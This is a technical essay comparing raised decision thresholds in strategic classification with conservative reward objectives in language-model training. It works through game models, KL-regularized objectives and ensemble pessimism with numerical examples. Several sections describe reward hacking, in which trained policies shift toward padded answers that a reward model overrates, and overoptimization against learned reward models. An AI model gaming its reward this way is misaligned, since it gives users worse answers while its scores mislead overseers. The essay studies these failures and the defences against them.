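# How Far Raised Decision Thresholds Map onto Conservative Reward Objectives

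## Two corrections for gaming: a higher bar and a lower score

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money to change their features and gain acceptance. A university that admits students by a known formula faces this problem, as does a website that filters spam. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they train a language model to write answers that a second, learned model scores highly, because an answer can score highly without being good.

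Classifier design and language model training each have a standard correction for gaming. The designer of a classifier can require a higher score than the true standard calls for. The developer of a language model can use a conservative reward, meaning a score lowered to allow for error in the scoring model, a practice known as reward pessimism. The corrections are similar in that both discount a number that gaming tends to inflate, but it is harder to say whether they are the same rule.

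### The applicant and the admissions score

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) begin *Strategic Classification* with a finding that a student's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home. If an admissions office put that number into its formula, parents who knew the formula could buy books nobody reads, because books are cheap. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, which means using methods that break no rule but give an unintended advantage. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Admissions offices already score features that applicants can polish. According to Fortune (2025), a student newspaper reported that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill was using AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of application essays.

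Hardt and colleagues model the story as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant reads it and may change his features from x to x′ at a manipulation cost, c(x, x′), that both players know. Jury succeeds when her classification of the changed features matches the correct classification of the original ones. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then responds. The follower's best response is the choice that maximizes his own payoff, given the leader's move.

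Contestant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. His best response is to change nothing if the classifier already accepts him. Otherwise, he finds the lowest-cost change that would get him accepted and makes it if it costs less than 2.

Where the classifier is a score with a bar, four quantities describe the situation:

- The true standard, τ0, is the quality at which Jury should accept a subject if nobody gamed.
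- The published threshold, t, is the score she actually demands.
- The threshold shift is the difference, t − τ0.
- The reach, d, is the largest rise in score that a subject would find worth its manipulation cost.

Suppose that every 0.01 of extra score costs Contestant 0.1. A rise of 0.20 then costs him 2, the whole value of acceptance, and his reach is 0.20. (Hardt and colleagues leave an indifferent Contestant where he stands. Letting him make the break-even move instead keeps the arithmetic tidy and matters only at the exact boundary.)

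### The language model and the reward model

A language model can be seen as a policy, π: a probability distribution over responses y to each prompt x. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way of training one on human judgement, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. They sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model, r, to the answers. The reward model is a learned function that scores responses and stands in for human judgement from then on. In the last stage the developers adjust the policy so that its responses score higher, while keeping it close to the model from which this stage began, the reference policy π_ref. They look for the policy that maximizes

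E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r] is the average score of the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would seldom produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually apply the reward model's score once, at the end of a response, and spread the penalty over the tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds its text).

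Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty stops the policy from drifting too far from responses like those the reward model learned from, where the model is accurate. The penalty also preserves some variety in the responses, because maximizing the score alone would favor a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one, so the rule is often shortened to π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. If π★ is the solution, the objective for any policy π at a given prompt equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π★). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π★, so no other policy does as well.

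*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the result as a tilt of the reference policy toward high-reward responses. A smaller β makes the tilt steeper, and as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference policy can produce. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the reference policy. Some developers choose this setting. For example, the experiments in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) set β to zero because their reward is exact, so there is no scoring error for the penalty to guard against.

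Learned reward models make errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true value of a response minus the score it receives. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward responses that score well but are worth less. An exploit is any way of raising the score without raising the quality it stands for.

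Padding answers is a familiar way to game a reward. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reward training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of chat prompts, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When the researchers rescaled the reward to account for length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

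Padding a response raises its score under some reward models but lowers it under others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models score a correct solution above an incorrect one on grade-school math problems. A model built on DeBERTa did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The other four reward models all did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them was right 81.2% of the time with concise solutions and 56.2% with wordy ones.

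### Two answers

An invented example can serve both settings if padding raises the score. In this example, quality and score share a scale from 0 to 1, the true standard is 0.55, and everyone's reach is 0.20.

| | True quality | Score as written | Highest score within reach | Deserves acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | No |

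Without gaming, a threshold of 0.55 separates the two answers correctly. But padding Answer B with some restated points and a confident summary can raise its score to 0.70 while its quality stays at 0.50. Answer B then passes the threshold and outranks the unpadded Answer A.

In an admissions setting, A and B are applicants, and padding means buying an attic full of books. If the published threshold is 0.55, applicant A has no reason to spend anything. Applicant B falls 0.05 short but can make up the difference at a cost of 0.5. Since acceptance is worth 2, B buys the books and gets in.

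In the reward-training version of this example, the policy divides its probability between Answer A as written and the padded Answer B. If the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores true quality, the solution above multiplies the odds in favor of A by exp(0.10/0.1), about 2.7, and the trained policy produces A 73% of the time. But the reward model scores the padded B at 0.70, so the odds shift toward B by the same factor and the policy produces B 73% of the time. The average score rises from 0.650 to 0.673, while average true quality falls from 0.550 to 0.527. The KL penalty is about 0.011, less than half of the 0.023 gained in score, so the new policy does better on the objective. With β at 0.02, the share of padded answers would exceed 99%.

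### What "maps onto" has to mean

We learn little by comparing the size of a threshold shift directly with the size of a reward deduction, because quite different rewards can have identical effects. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, since the addition cancels against the normalizing term Z(x).

The two corrections must be compared by their outcomes. For a classifier, the outcome is the accepted set, meaning the subjects accepted after everyone has made a best response. For reward training, it is the trained policy. One correction maps onto the other if both lead to the same accepted set or the same trained policy. This requires them to agree on Answer A, Answer B and every other possible answer, not just to work against padding in general. If the outcome is a policy, the probabilities must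 also match.

Agreement of this kind can be more or less secure. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) compares game theory with reinforcement learning, concept by concept. For each pair of concepts, he checks whether some translation between the two models preserves the value of every strategy, and therefore the solutions; a similar form is never enough. He then grades the correspondences on a scale of three strengths.

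A *definitional identity* holds when two models are the same object under two names, so their equivalence needs no proof. For example, "best response" in game theory and "greedy policy improvement" in reinforcement learning both mean picking the most valuable action while everyone else's behavior stays fixed.

An *exact reduction* holds when two models are formulated differently and a theorem shows how to convert solutions of one into solutions of the other. For example, an agent may have to act without seeing which of two rooms contains an object, using a sensor that is right 85% of the time. Two readings of "left" raise the probability of the left room from 0.50 to 0.85 and then to 0.97, and that probability is all the agent needs to remember. An optimal plan based on the probability is also optimal for the original problem. However, the agent now has to plan over a continuum of probabilities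 instead of two rooms.

A *structural analogy* is weaker. The two models share a form, but the solutions carry over only under an assumption that the general case violates. For example, an AI system that learns among other systems can correctly treat them as part of its surroundings only while they do not change, so this approach fails once they learn too. Garrido-Merchán complains that the literature is full of analogies stated as if they were identities.

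Garrido-Merchán also links the two settings. He treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a Stackelberg game. The leader is the designer, who selects the reward model and the penalty coefficient β. The follower is the policy optimizer, whose best response is the policy that maximizes E[r] − β·KL. In this framing, reward hacking is the expected best response to a misspecified commitment, much like a contractor making the most of a badly written contract. Garrido-Merchán likens the KL penalty to a limited-liability clause because it limits how far the follower can move from the reference policy. Earlier in the year, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had assigned the roles in the same way in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, with the provider of the reward model as leader and the language model as the follower that best-responds under the penalty.

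On this reading, the reward designer plays the role of Jury and the policy optimizer plays Contestant. By Garrido-Merchán's own criterion, the two settings so far share only a form. Contestant incurs a penalty c(x, x′) for changing his features, while the optimizer incurs a penalty β·KL for moving probability from some responses to others, and the game's outline does not establish whether these penalties have the same effect. When does raising the published threshold above the true standard accept the same answers, or produce the same trained policy, as lowering the reward wherever the reward model may be wrong?

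## Why the best published threshold lies above the true standard

Any comparison of the two corrections depends on how far a designer should raise the threshold. In the simplest version of the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, the designer should raise it by an amount equal to the reach.

In that game, Jury tries to judge Contestant by his original features, so gaming can change how he appears to Jury but not the correct verdict.

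### One score and one price

Suppose the only feature is a score. Acceptance is worth u more to a subject than rejection. Raising the score itself reduces the subject's utility by α per unit, and lowering it has no such effect. The best threshold then follows from the game in three steps.

1. A subject with true score q can reach a threshold t by paying α(t − q). This is worthwhile if the payment is at most u, so the reach is d = u/α.
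2. Publishing t therefore lets in everyone whose true score is at least t − d.
3. Jury wants to let in everyone whose true score is at least τ0. The two groups coincide when t − d = τ0.

The best threshold is therefore

t* = τ0 + d = τ0 + u/α

A lower threshold lets in subjects who fall short of the true standard, and a higher one keeps out subjects who meet it.

For applicants A and B, u is 2 and α is 10, so the reach is 0.20 and the best threshold is 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75. Padding can take B from 0.50 to 0.70 at most, which now fails. Reaching 0.75 would cost B 2.5, more than acceptance is worth, so B has no reason to pad. Applicant A can pad up to 0.80 but needs only 0.75 to pass, which costs 1.5.

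Jury now judges both applicants correctly, but only because A games too. If A submits the application as written, its score of 0.60 falls short and Jury refuses a deserving applicant. If A games and gets in, A's payoff is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, whereas admission without gaming would have given A +1.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with whole-number scores from 1 to 100 and a true standard of 50. Acceptance is worth 1, and each added point subtracts one third from that. Subjects raise their scores only if they come out strictly ahead, so they add at most two points, since three would use up the whole gain. Publishing a threshold of 52 gives perfect accuracy because a subject at 50 will give up two thirds to reach it, while a subject at 49 will not try.

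The formula implies that the shift shrinks as manipulation becomes harder. Simulations in *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) show the same pattern in a game where the decision maker can also abstain. The best abstention threshold was high when manipulation was easy and approached the threshold for truthful subjects as manipulation became prohibitively difficult.

A single threshold cannot suit subjects with different reaches. If a second group of applicants pays 20 per unit of score, its reach is only 0.10. With 0.75 published, the effective bar is 0.55 for the first group and 0.65 for the second, so Jury wrongly rejects everyone in the second group who falls between 0.55 and 0.65. Publishing 0.65 would correct that error but would admit members of the first group from 0.45 upward. Braverman and Garg construct an example in which a minority with different costs gets less accurate verdicts than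 the majority, whether its costs are higher or lower. In some cases, adding noise to the scores makes the verdicts equally accurate for both groups and raises overall accuracy.

Jury may also do better with a lottery than with a threshold. Suppose the chance of admission rises linearly from zero at a score of 0.45 to certainty at 0.65. For someone in the first group, an extra 0.01 of score would then add 5 percentage points to the chance of admission. That is worth 0.1, which equals the cost of the extra score, so nobody gains by padding. However, A would get in only 75% of the time, and B would get in 25% of the time. Braverman and Garg study a Jury who cares about accuracy minus the gaming costs of qualified subjects. For a broad class of costs, they prove that her best rule, even when lotteries are allowed, is one under which nobody games.

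### Many features, one threshold

An application usually has many features, and it is not obvious that a threshold on one number is the best rule. Hardt and colleagues prove that it is when costs are *separable*, meaning that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c2(y) − c1(x)}

Here c1(x) depends only on where Contestant starts, and c2(y) only on where he ends up. In the book example, both functions give the price of the books in a household. Going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. The definition also requires every value of c1 to be a value of c2, so Contestant always has a free option.

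A threshold suffices because any classifier f, however intricate, affects who gets in only through s, the lowest value of c2 among the features it accepts. Contestant cares only about getting in, so he looks for the lowest-cost way in, which costs s − c1(x), or nothing if that is negative. He takes it if the cost is less than 2, that is, if c1(x) > s − 2. Jury can therefore replace f with the rule "accept y if c2(y) ≥ s" without changing the accepted set.

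The published bar is s, and the effective bar is s − 2, where 2 is the value of acceptance. When the score is the only feature, c1 and c2 both equal α times the score, so dividing s − 2 by α gives t − d again.

The result does not guarantee perfect accuracy. If two applicants own the same number of books but only one deserves a place, no classifier can separate them, because each can copy the rest of the other's application for free. So Jury can do no better than the best threshold on what is costly to change.

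Hardt and colleagues propose a simple algorithm for finding that threshold. It computes c1 for each labeled example and tries every threshold at which some verdict would change. For each candidate s, it counts the errors that an effective threshold of s − 2 would make, and it publishes the s with the fewest errors. With enough examples, its accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible. This holds even when the correct classifier is computationally hard to learn, because Contestant's moves smooth out the detail that makes it hard.

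*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) explains this ease with the strategic VC-dimension, which is the largest number of subjects that a family of classifiers can sort in every possible way after the subjects have gamed the classifier. The number of examples needed for learning grows with this dimension. Under separable costs, it is at most 2 for any family of classifiers, provided that every subject prefers one verdict to the other.

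Many designers start from a weighted score, w1x1 + w2x2 + …, and each feature has its own price αi per unit. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, derive the threshold shift for this case:

shift = u · max(wi/αi)

A subject raises their score most by spending all their money on the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. Suppose the essay has weight 0.6 and costs 6 per unit to improve, while the exam has weight 0.4 and costs 10. One unit of money adds 0.10 to the score if spent on the essay but only 0.04 if spent on the exam. If acceptance is worth 2, the threshold should rise by 0.20, and making the exam harder to game would not change this. These costs are not separable, because a drop in one feature earns no credit toward a rise in another. Even so, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that every subject who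 games under the shifted rule gets the verdict the original rule would have given their true features.

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, about half of them spam. They roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. Removing a web address defeats the message's purpose, while changing the number of words matters little. They then simulated spammers who gamed each classifier. Their algorithm outperformed a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little, and even when the estimates differed considerably from the losses the spammers faced.

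### Several routes and general costs

Contestant may have more than one way to game, each with its own price. Suppose two agencies prepare applications. The first charges for books and includes certificates for free, and the second does the reverse. Contestant uses whichever is cheaper, so his cost is the minimum of two separable costs.

If Jury required only books, everyone short of books would go to the second agency. Hardt and colleagues show that she needs to consider only rules that set one threshold for each cost and accept only applicants who meet every threshold. Suppose she demands books and certificates worth 7 each. An applicant with books worth 6 and no certificates pays the first agency 1 and meets both demands. An applicant with books and certificates worth 4 each would have to pay either agency 3, which is more than acceptance is worth, so they buy nothing and are rejected.

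The published rule therefore requires applicants to meet every threshold, but an applicant gets in by starting close enough to any one of them. Hardt and colleagues' appendix proof is correct on this point, but their printed algorithm counts errors with a minimum over the thresholds, which would wrongly require applicants to start close to all of them.

For a finite population, taking the minimum of enough separable costs can reproduce any cost function. But this may require as many separable costs as the square of the population size, and the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of costs.

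Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, finding a classifier close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if Jury knows the correct verdict on everyone and the cost is a metric, meaning that a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct move.

The proof uses only two costs for moving between points, 1.5 and 2.5. Acceptance is worth 2, so moving to an accepted point is worthwhile only when it costs 1.5. Accepting a point therefore lets in all of its neighbors, the points that can reach it at that cost, including some that Jury would rather keep out. The proof arranges the neighbors so that choosing the best points to accept would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once.

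Jury might instead settle for a local optimum, a classifier that no small change improves. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding one of these is PLS-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = PLS, another equality that is widely doubted. The result also holds when costs are metric and Jury knows the correct verdicts.

Restricting Jury to linear classifiers makes a good rule easier to find in some cases. Sundaram and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a linear rule that classifies everyone correctly after gaming, provided that such a rule exists, all subjects value acceptance equally, and the cost of a change is a norm (a standard measure of length) that doesn't depend on the starting point. If subjects may value acceptance differently, or even prefer rejection, fitting a linear rule to the training examples becomes NP-hard.

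For general costs, there may be no threshold shift. The best classifier can accept a scattered set of points that no score puts in order, and a designer cannot obtain it by adding a margin to the true standard.

### What the higher threshold costs deserving subjects

Applicant A had to spend 1.5 to receive a verdict that would have been free without gaming. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) study this expense in general in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Subjects in their model differ in outcome likelihood, the probability that someone with given features has a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. They assume that acceptance is worth 1, that moving to a higher likelihood costs more the further a subject moves, and that moving to a lower one is free.

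Without gaming, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose likelihood is at least τ0 = 0.5. With gaming, the most accurate threshold is τ*, the highest threshold that a subject with a likelihood of 0.5 would still find worth the cost of reaching. Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* of a threshold as the average cost of getting accepted for subjects who will turn out well. They prove that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy up to τ*, never raises accuracy beyond τ*, and never lowers the burden. Any threshold more accurate than τ0 also imposes a strictly higher burden.

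To measure the trade-off, suppose that likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that raising one's apparent likelihood costs 5 per unit. The reach is then 0.20, and τ* is 0.70. A published threshold τ accepts everyone whose likelihood is at least a = τ − 0.20. Its accuracy is 0.5 + a − a², and its social burden is 5τ³/3.

| Published threshold | Lowest likelihood that gets in | Accuracy | Social burden |
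|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (τ0) | 0.30 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 0.70 (τ*) | 0.50 | 75% | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 74% | 0.85 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 gains three points of accuracy and adds 0.15 to the burden. Raising it again to 0.70 gains one more point and adds another 0.21. Beyond τ*, accuracy falls while the burden keeps rising, so no designer who cares about either has reason to raise the threshold past τ*. Milli and colleagues regard any threshold from τ0 to τ* as open to choice, and they expect a designer who takes the burden seriously to stop somewhere in the middle. In this example 0.60 looks like the better choice, because the first half of the shift brings most of the accuracy gain.

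The burden can also fall unevenly. If the same change requires twice as much from one group as from another and the groups are otherwise alike, the first group's burden is twice as high at every threshold, so the gap between the groups widens as the threshold rises. In the example, the gap would grow from 0.21 at τ0 to 0.57 at τ*.

Groups that face the same costs can still start from different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Black borrowers who would repay therefore had to raise their scores more, on average, to reach the threshold, and under a simple linear cost, each increase in the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

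### When the effort is real

So far, effort has changed only appearances. But an applicant who takes extra courses to raise a score may also become a better student. Shrivastava and colleagues analyze the case in which a subject who moves to new features acquires the chance of success that goes with them. One of their lemmas places the best threshold for this case between the true standard and the best threshold under pure gaming:

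τ0 ≤ best threshold with improvement ≤ τ0 + d

The lemma assumes a single feature, a chance of success that rises strictly with it, and a constant cost per unit for raising it. It also assumes that the link between the feature and success stays the same when people change their feature. For example, a student who reaches a given score by taking extra courses must be as likely to succeed as students who started with that score.

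In this setting, raising the threshold a little makes some subjects who could barely reach the old one give up, so Jury loses people who would have improved in the course of qualifying. It also makes everyone who still tries do more to qualify, so more of them succeed. The first effect favors a lower threshold than would be best under pure gaming, and the second favors a higher one.

In the example with evenly spread likelihoods, the two effects cancel exactly, so the best threshold stays at 0.70. Accuracy there is 77% instead of 75%. If the chance of success rose only half as fast above 0.60, the best threshold would drop to about 0.67.

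The lemma's lower bound is correct, but the proof of its upper bound reverses an inequality, and that bound needs a further condition. As a counterexample, suppose the reach is 0.20 and the chance of success is 0.50 at a score of 0.50, 0.55 at 0.70 and 0.95 at 0.75. Nearly all subjects score between 0.60 and 0.70. The best threshold under pure gaming is τ0 + d = 0.70. If improvement is real, publishing 0.70 brings nearly everyone up to 0.70, where 45% of them fail. Publishing 0.75 brings the same people up to 0.75, where only 5% fail, so the best threshold lies above τ0 + d. The upper bound holds if subjects are spread evenly and the chance of success rises at a constant or slowing rate above τ0.

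Shrivastava and colleagues also prove that a designer who cannot tell how much people will improve does better with the threshold for pure gaming than with the true standard. For a single feature, a short argument proves this by comparing the two thresholds subject by subject, and it does not depend on the faulty step.

- Subjects between τ0 − d and τ0 would climb to a threshold of τ0 and succeed half the time. A threshold of τ0 + d keeps them out, and that verdict is right at least half the time.
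- Subjects between τ0 and τ0 + d would get in as they are under the lower threshold. The higher one makes them climb to τ0 + d first, which raises their chance of success.
- For everyone else, the two thresholds give the same verdict and leave the chance of success unchanged.

In the example with evenly spread likelihoods, the higher threshold is right 77% of the time and the true standard 73%.

Trained classifiers mostly followed this ordering when Shrivastava and colleagues simulated improving subjects on four real data sets and one synthetic one. A method that accounts only for gaming made fewer errors than a standard classifier on four of the five. On census income data, its error was 19.5%, compared with 40.6% for the standard classifier. The exception was law school data, where its error was 30.1%, compared with 5.3%. A method that also estimates how much subjects will improve had the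 lowest error on every data set but one, where it came within 0.3 percentage points of the best.

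## How conservative rewards lower the score of doubtful responses

Unlike a higher threshold, which raises the score a subject needs, a conservative reward lowers the scores themselves. A response loses little if the reward model has good evidence about it, and a lot if its score is close to a guess.

### Why training finds overrated responses

A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. Even if these errors average to zero, reward training favors the overrated responses, because it shifts probability toward responses with high scores.

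*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds this effect for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors average zero and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most σ·√(2 log n) on average. The bound grows with n. With σ at 0.1, it is 0.12 for two responses and 0.26 for 32.

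In a synthetic experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) recount in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization. Larger reward models and more data reduced it but did not remove it.

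Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's win rate against its own starting version rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest did not select the best version.

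### A lower bound on what a policy is worth

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give a conservative rule, supported by a proof, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ. People compare pairs of responses and usually prefer the one with the higher reward. The developer computes θ̂, the weights that make the observed choices most likely. The standard method uses this point estimate as it is, and the pessimistic method adds three steps.

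1. Form a confidence set Θ, containing all weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ f. The matrix Σ records how often the comparisons tested each direction in feature space, so the set is narrow in well-tested directions and wide in others. The radius f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.
2. Value each policy by the least favorable weights in the set: Ĵ(π) = min over θ in Θ of E[θ·φ(x, π(x))].
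3. Choose the policy with the highest Ĵ.

The minimum has a closed form. If φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, then

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·φ̄ − f·‖Σ^(−1/2) φ̄‖

This is a lower confidence bound: the estimated value minus a margin that grows as the policy relies on features that the data seldom tested. (Zhu and colleagues also add a small constant to Σ and measure features from a reference point, since comparisons reveal only differences.)

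An example with four responses to one prompt shows why the margin is needed. The true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate after one misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between Responses 1 and 2. These determine the second weight precisely but give no information about the first, which must be estimated from a single comparison of Responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better, but human choices are noisy, and Response 2 wins 27% of the time. When Response 2 wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so the estimate goes as high as the model allows, about 1.36 when n is large. The policy then picks Response 1, which is 1.0 worse than Response 4.

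More comparisons of Responses 1 and 2 do not help. For large n the expected loss stays near 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it never falls below 0.1.

The pessimistic method avoids the mistake whenever the confidence set contains the true weights. The worst-case reward is then at most −0.9 for Response 1 and at most −1.0 for Response 2, while Response 3 has reward 0 under any weights. The method therefore picks Response 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. As n grows, the margin on Response 4 shrinks and the loss goes to 0.

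The general proof splits the loss of the chosen policy π̂, compared with the best policy π*, into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The last cannot be positive either, because Ĵ takes the minimum over a set that contains the truth and so never overstates a policy's value. That leaves the first bracket, which is the amount by which the method underrates the best policy. The developer therefore needs good data only about the responses that the best policy would give. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than a constant factor.

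The confidence set depends on the reward being linear. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not be able to apply the algorithm directly when the reward model is a neural network.

### Several reward models in place of a confidence set

Developers can roughly measure doubt by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. Even models with the same design can disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

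Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores R1, …, Rk that the members of an ensemble give a response:

- **Mean:** (R1 + … + Rk)/k
- **Minimum:** min(R1, …, Rk)
- **Variance rule:** mean − λ · variance, where the developer chooses λ

One member that badly overrates a response can pull up the mean reward, so the mean is not conservative. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. It needs no coefficient, but a single member that underrates a good response can give it a low reward. The variance rule deducts more from responses on which the members disagree more. None of the three can correct an error that all members share.

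Taking the minimum score for each response is more pessimistic than the worst case of Zhu and colleagues, who look for the reward function least favorable to a policy as a whole. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. A policy that gives each response half the time has a value of 0.5 under either member, so its worst-case value is 0.5. Taking the minimum response by response gives the policy a value of 0, which is lower than its value under either member.

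Some developers deduct a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking lists of items, uses the mean minus 0.01 standard deviations. The choice affects tuning because doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. A developer who deducts the variance would then have to halve λ to keep the same balance.

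Besides disagreement, prediction error can signal doubt. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network and makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. The paper proves, in a deliberately simplified model, that pessimism based on this idea improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling.

### One formula behind the three rules

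Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble rules from a single expression. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and replace r in the training objective with

r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

The average E is taken over p, which for an ensemble means over its members with equal weight. Because exp(−r/β) is largest when r is low, low rewards dominate the average, and more so as β shrinks. The expression gives the optimal value of a worst-case problem in which an adversary may shift p toward low rewards but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from p.

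The three rules follow:

- As β grows without limit, r̃ approaches the mean.
- As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum.
- If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For other distributions, the variance rule keeps the first two terms of an infinite series and drops the rest, including the term for skew.

Hahami and colleagues call this coefficient β because they set it equal to the coefficient on the KL penalty, which saves the developer from tuning λ. They point out, however, that the KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves, while the other sets how pessimistic the reward is. A developer may choose the two separately.

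The deduction comes from the decision to guard against a bad case, not from uncertainty itself. When Hahami and colleagues treat training as Bayesian inference and average over the uncertain reward, they get β · log E[exp(r/β)], the mirror image of the conservative formula. If the reward is normally distributed, this adds σ²/(2β) to the mean instead of subtracting it.

### Ten reward models, two low scores

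Hahami and colleagues illustrate their formula with a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect response high and two score it low. Suppose the response is the padded Answer B from the earlier example, whose true quality is 0.50, and that eight members score it 0.75 and two score it 0.50. The mean is 0.70, the same score it had before, and the variance is 0.8 · 0.05² + 0.2 · 0.20² = 0.01.

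The formula then gives

r̃ = −β · log(0.8 · exp(−0.75/β) + 0.2 · exp(−0.50/β))

Suppose also that all ten members score the unpadded Answer A at 0.60, so every rule leaves its reward at 0.60. The reference policy produces each answer half the time, and training uses the same β as the reward. The solution from the first section, π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), then determines how often the trained policy produces the padded answer.

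| Rule | Reward for padded B, β = 0.1 | Share of padded B | Reward for padded B, β = 0.02 | Share of padded B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.700 | 73% | 0.700 | 99.3% |
| Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | 0.650 | 62% | 0.450 | 0.06% |
| Exact formula | 0.633 | 58% | 0.532 | 3% |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 27% | 0.500 | 0.7% |

At β = 0.1, only the minimum ranks the answers correctly. The exact formula puts 75% of its weight on the two low scores but still scores padded B at 0.633, above Answer A. The variance rule deducts less because it ignores the skew in the scores. The low scores lie much further from the mean than the high ones.

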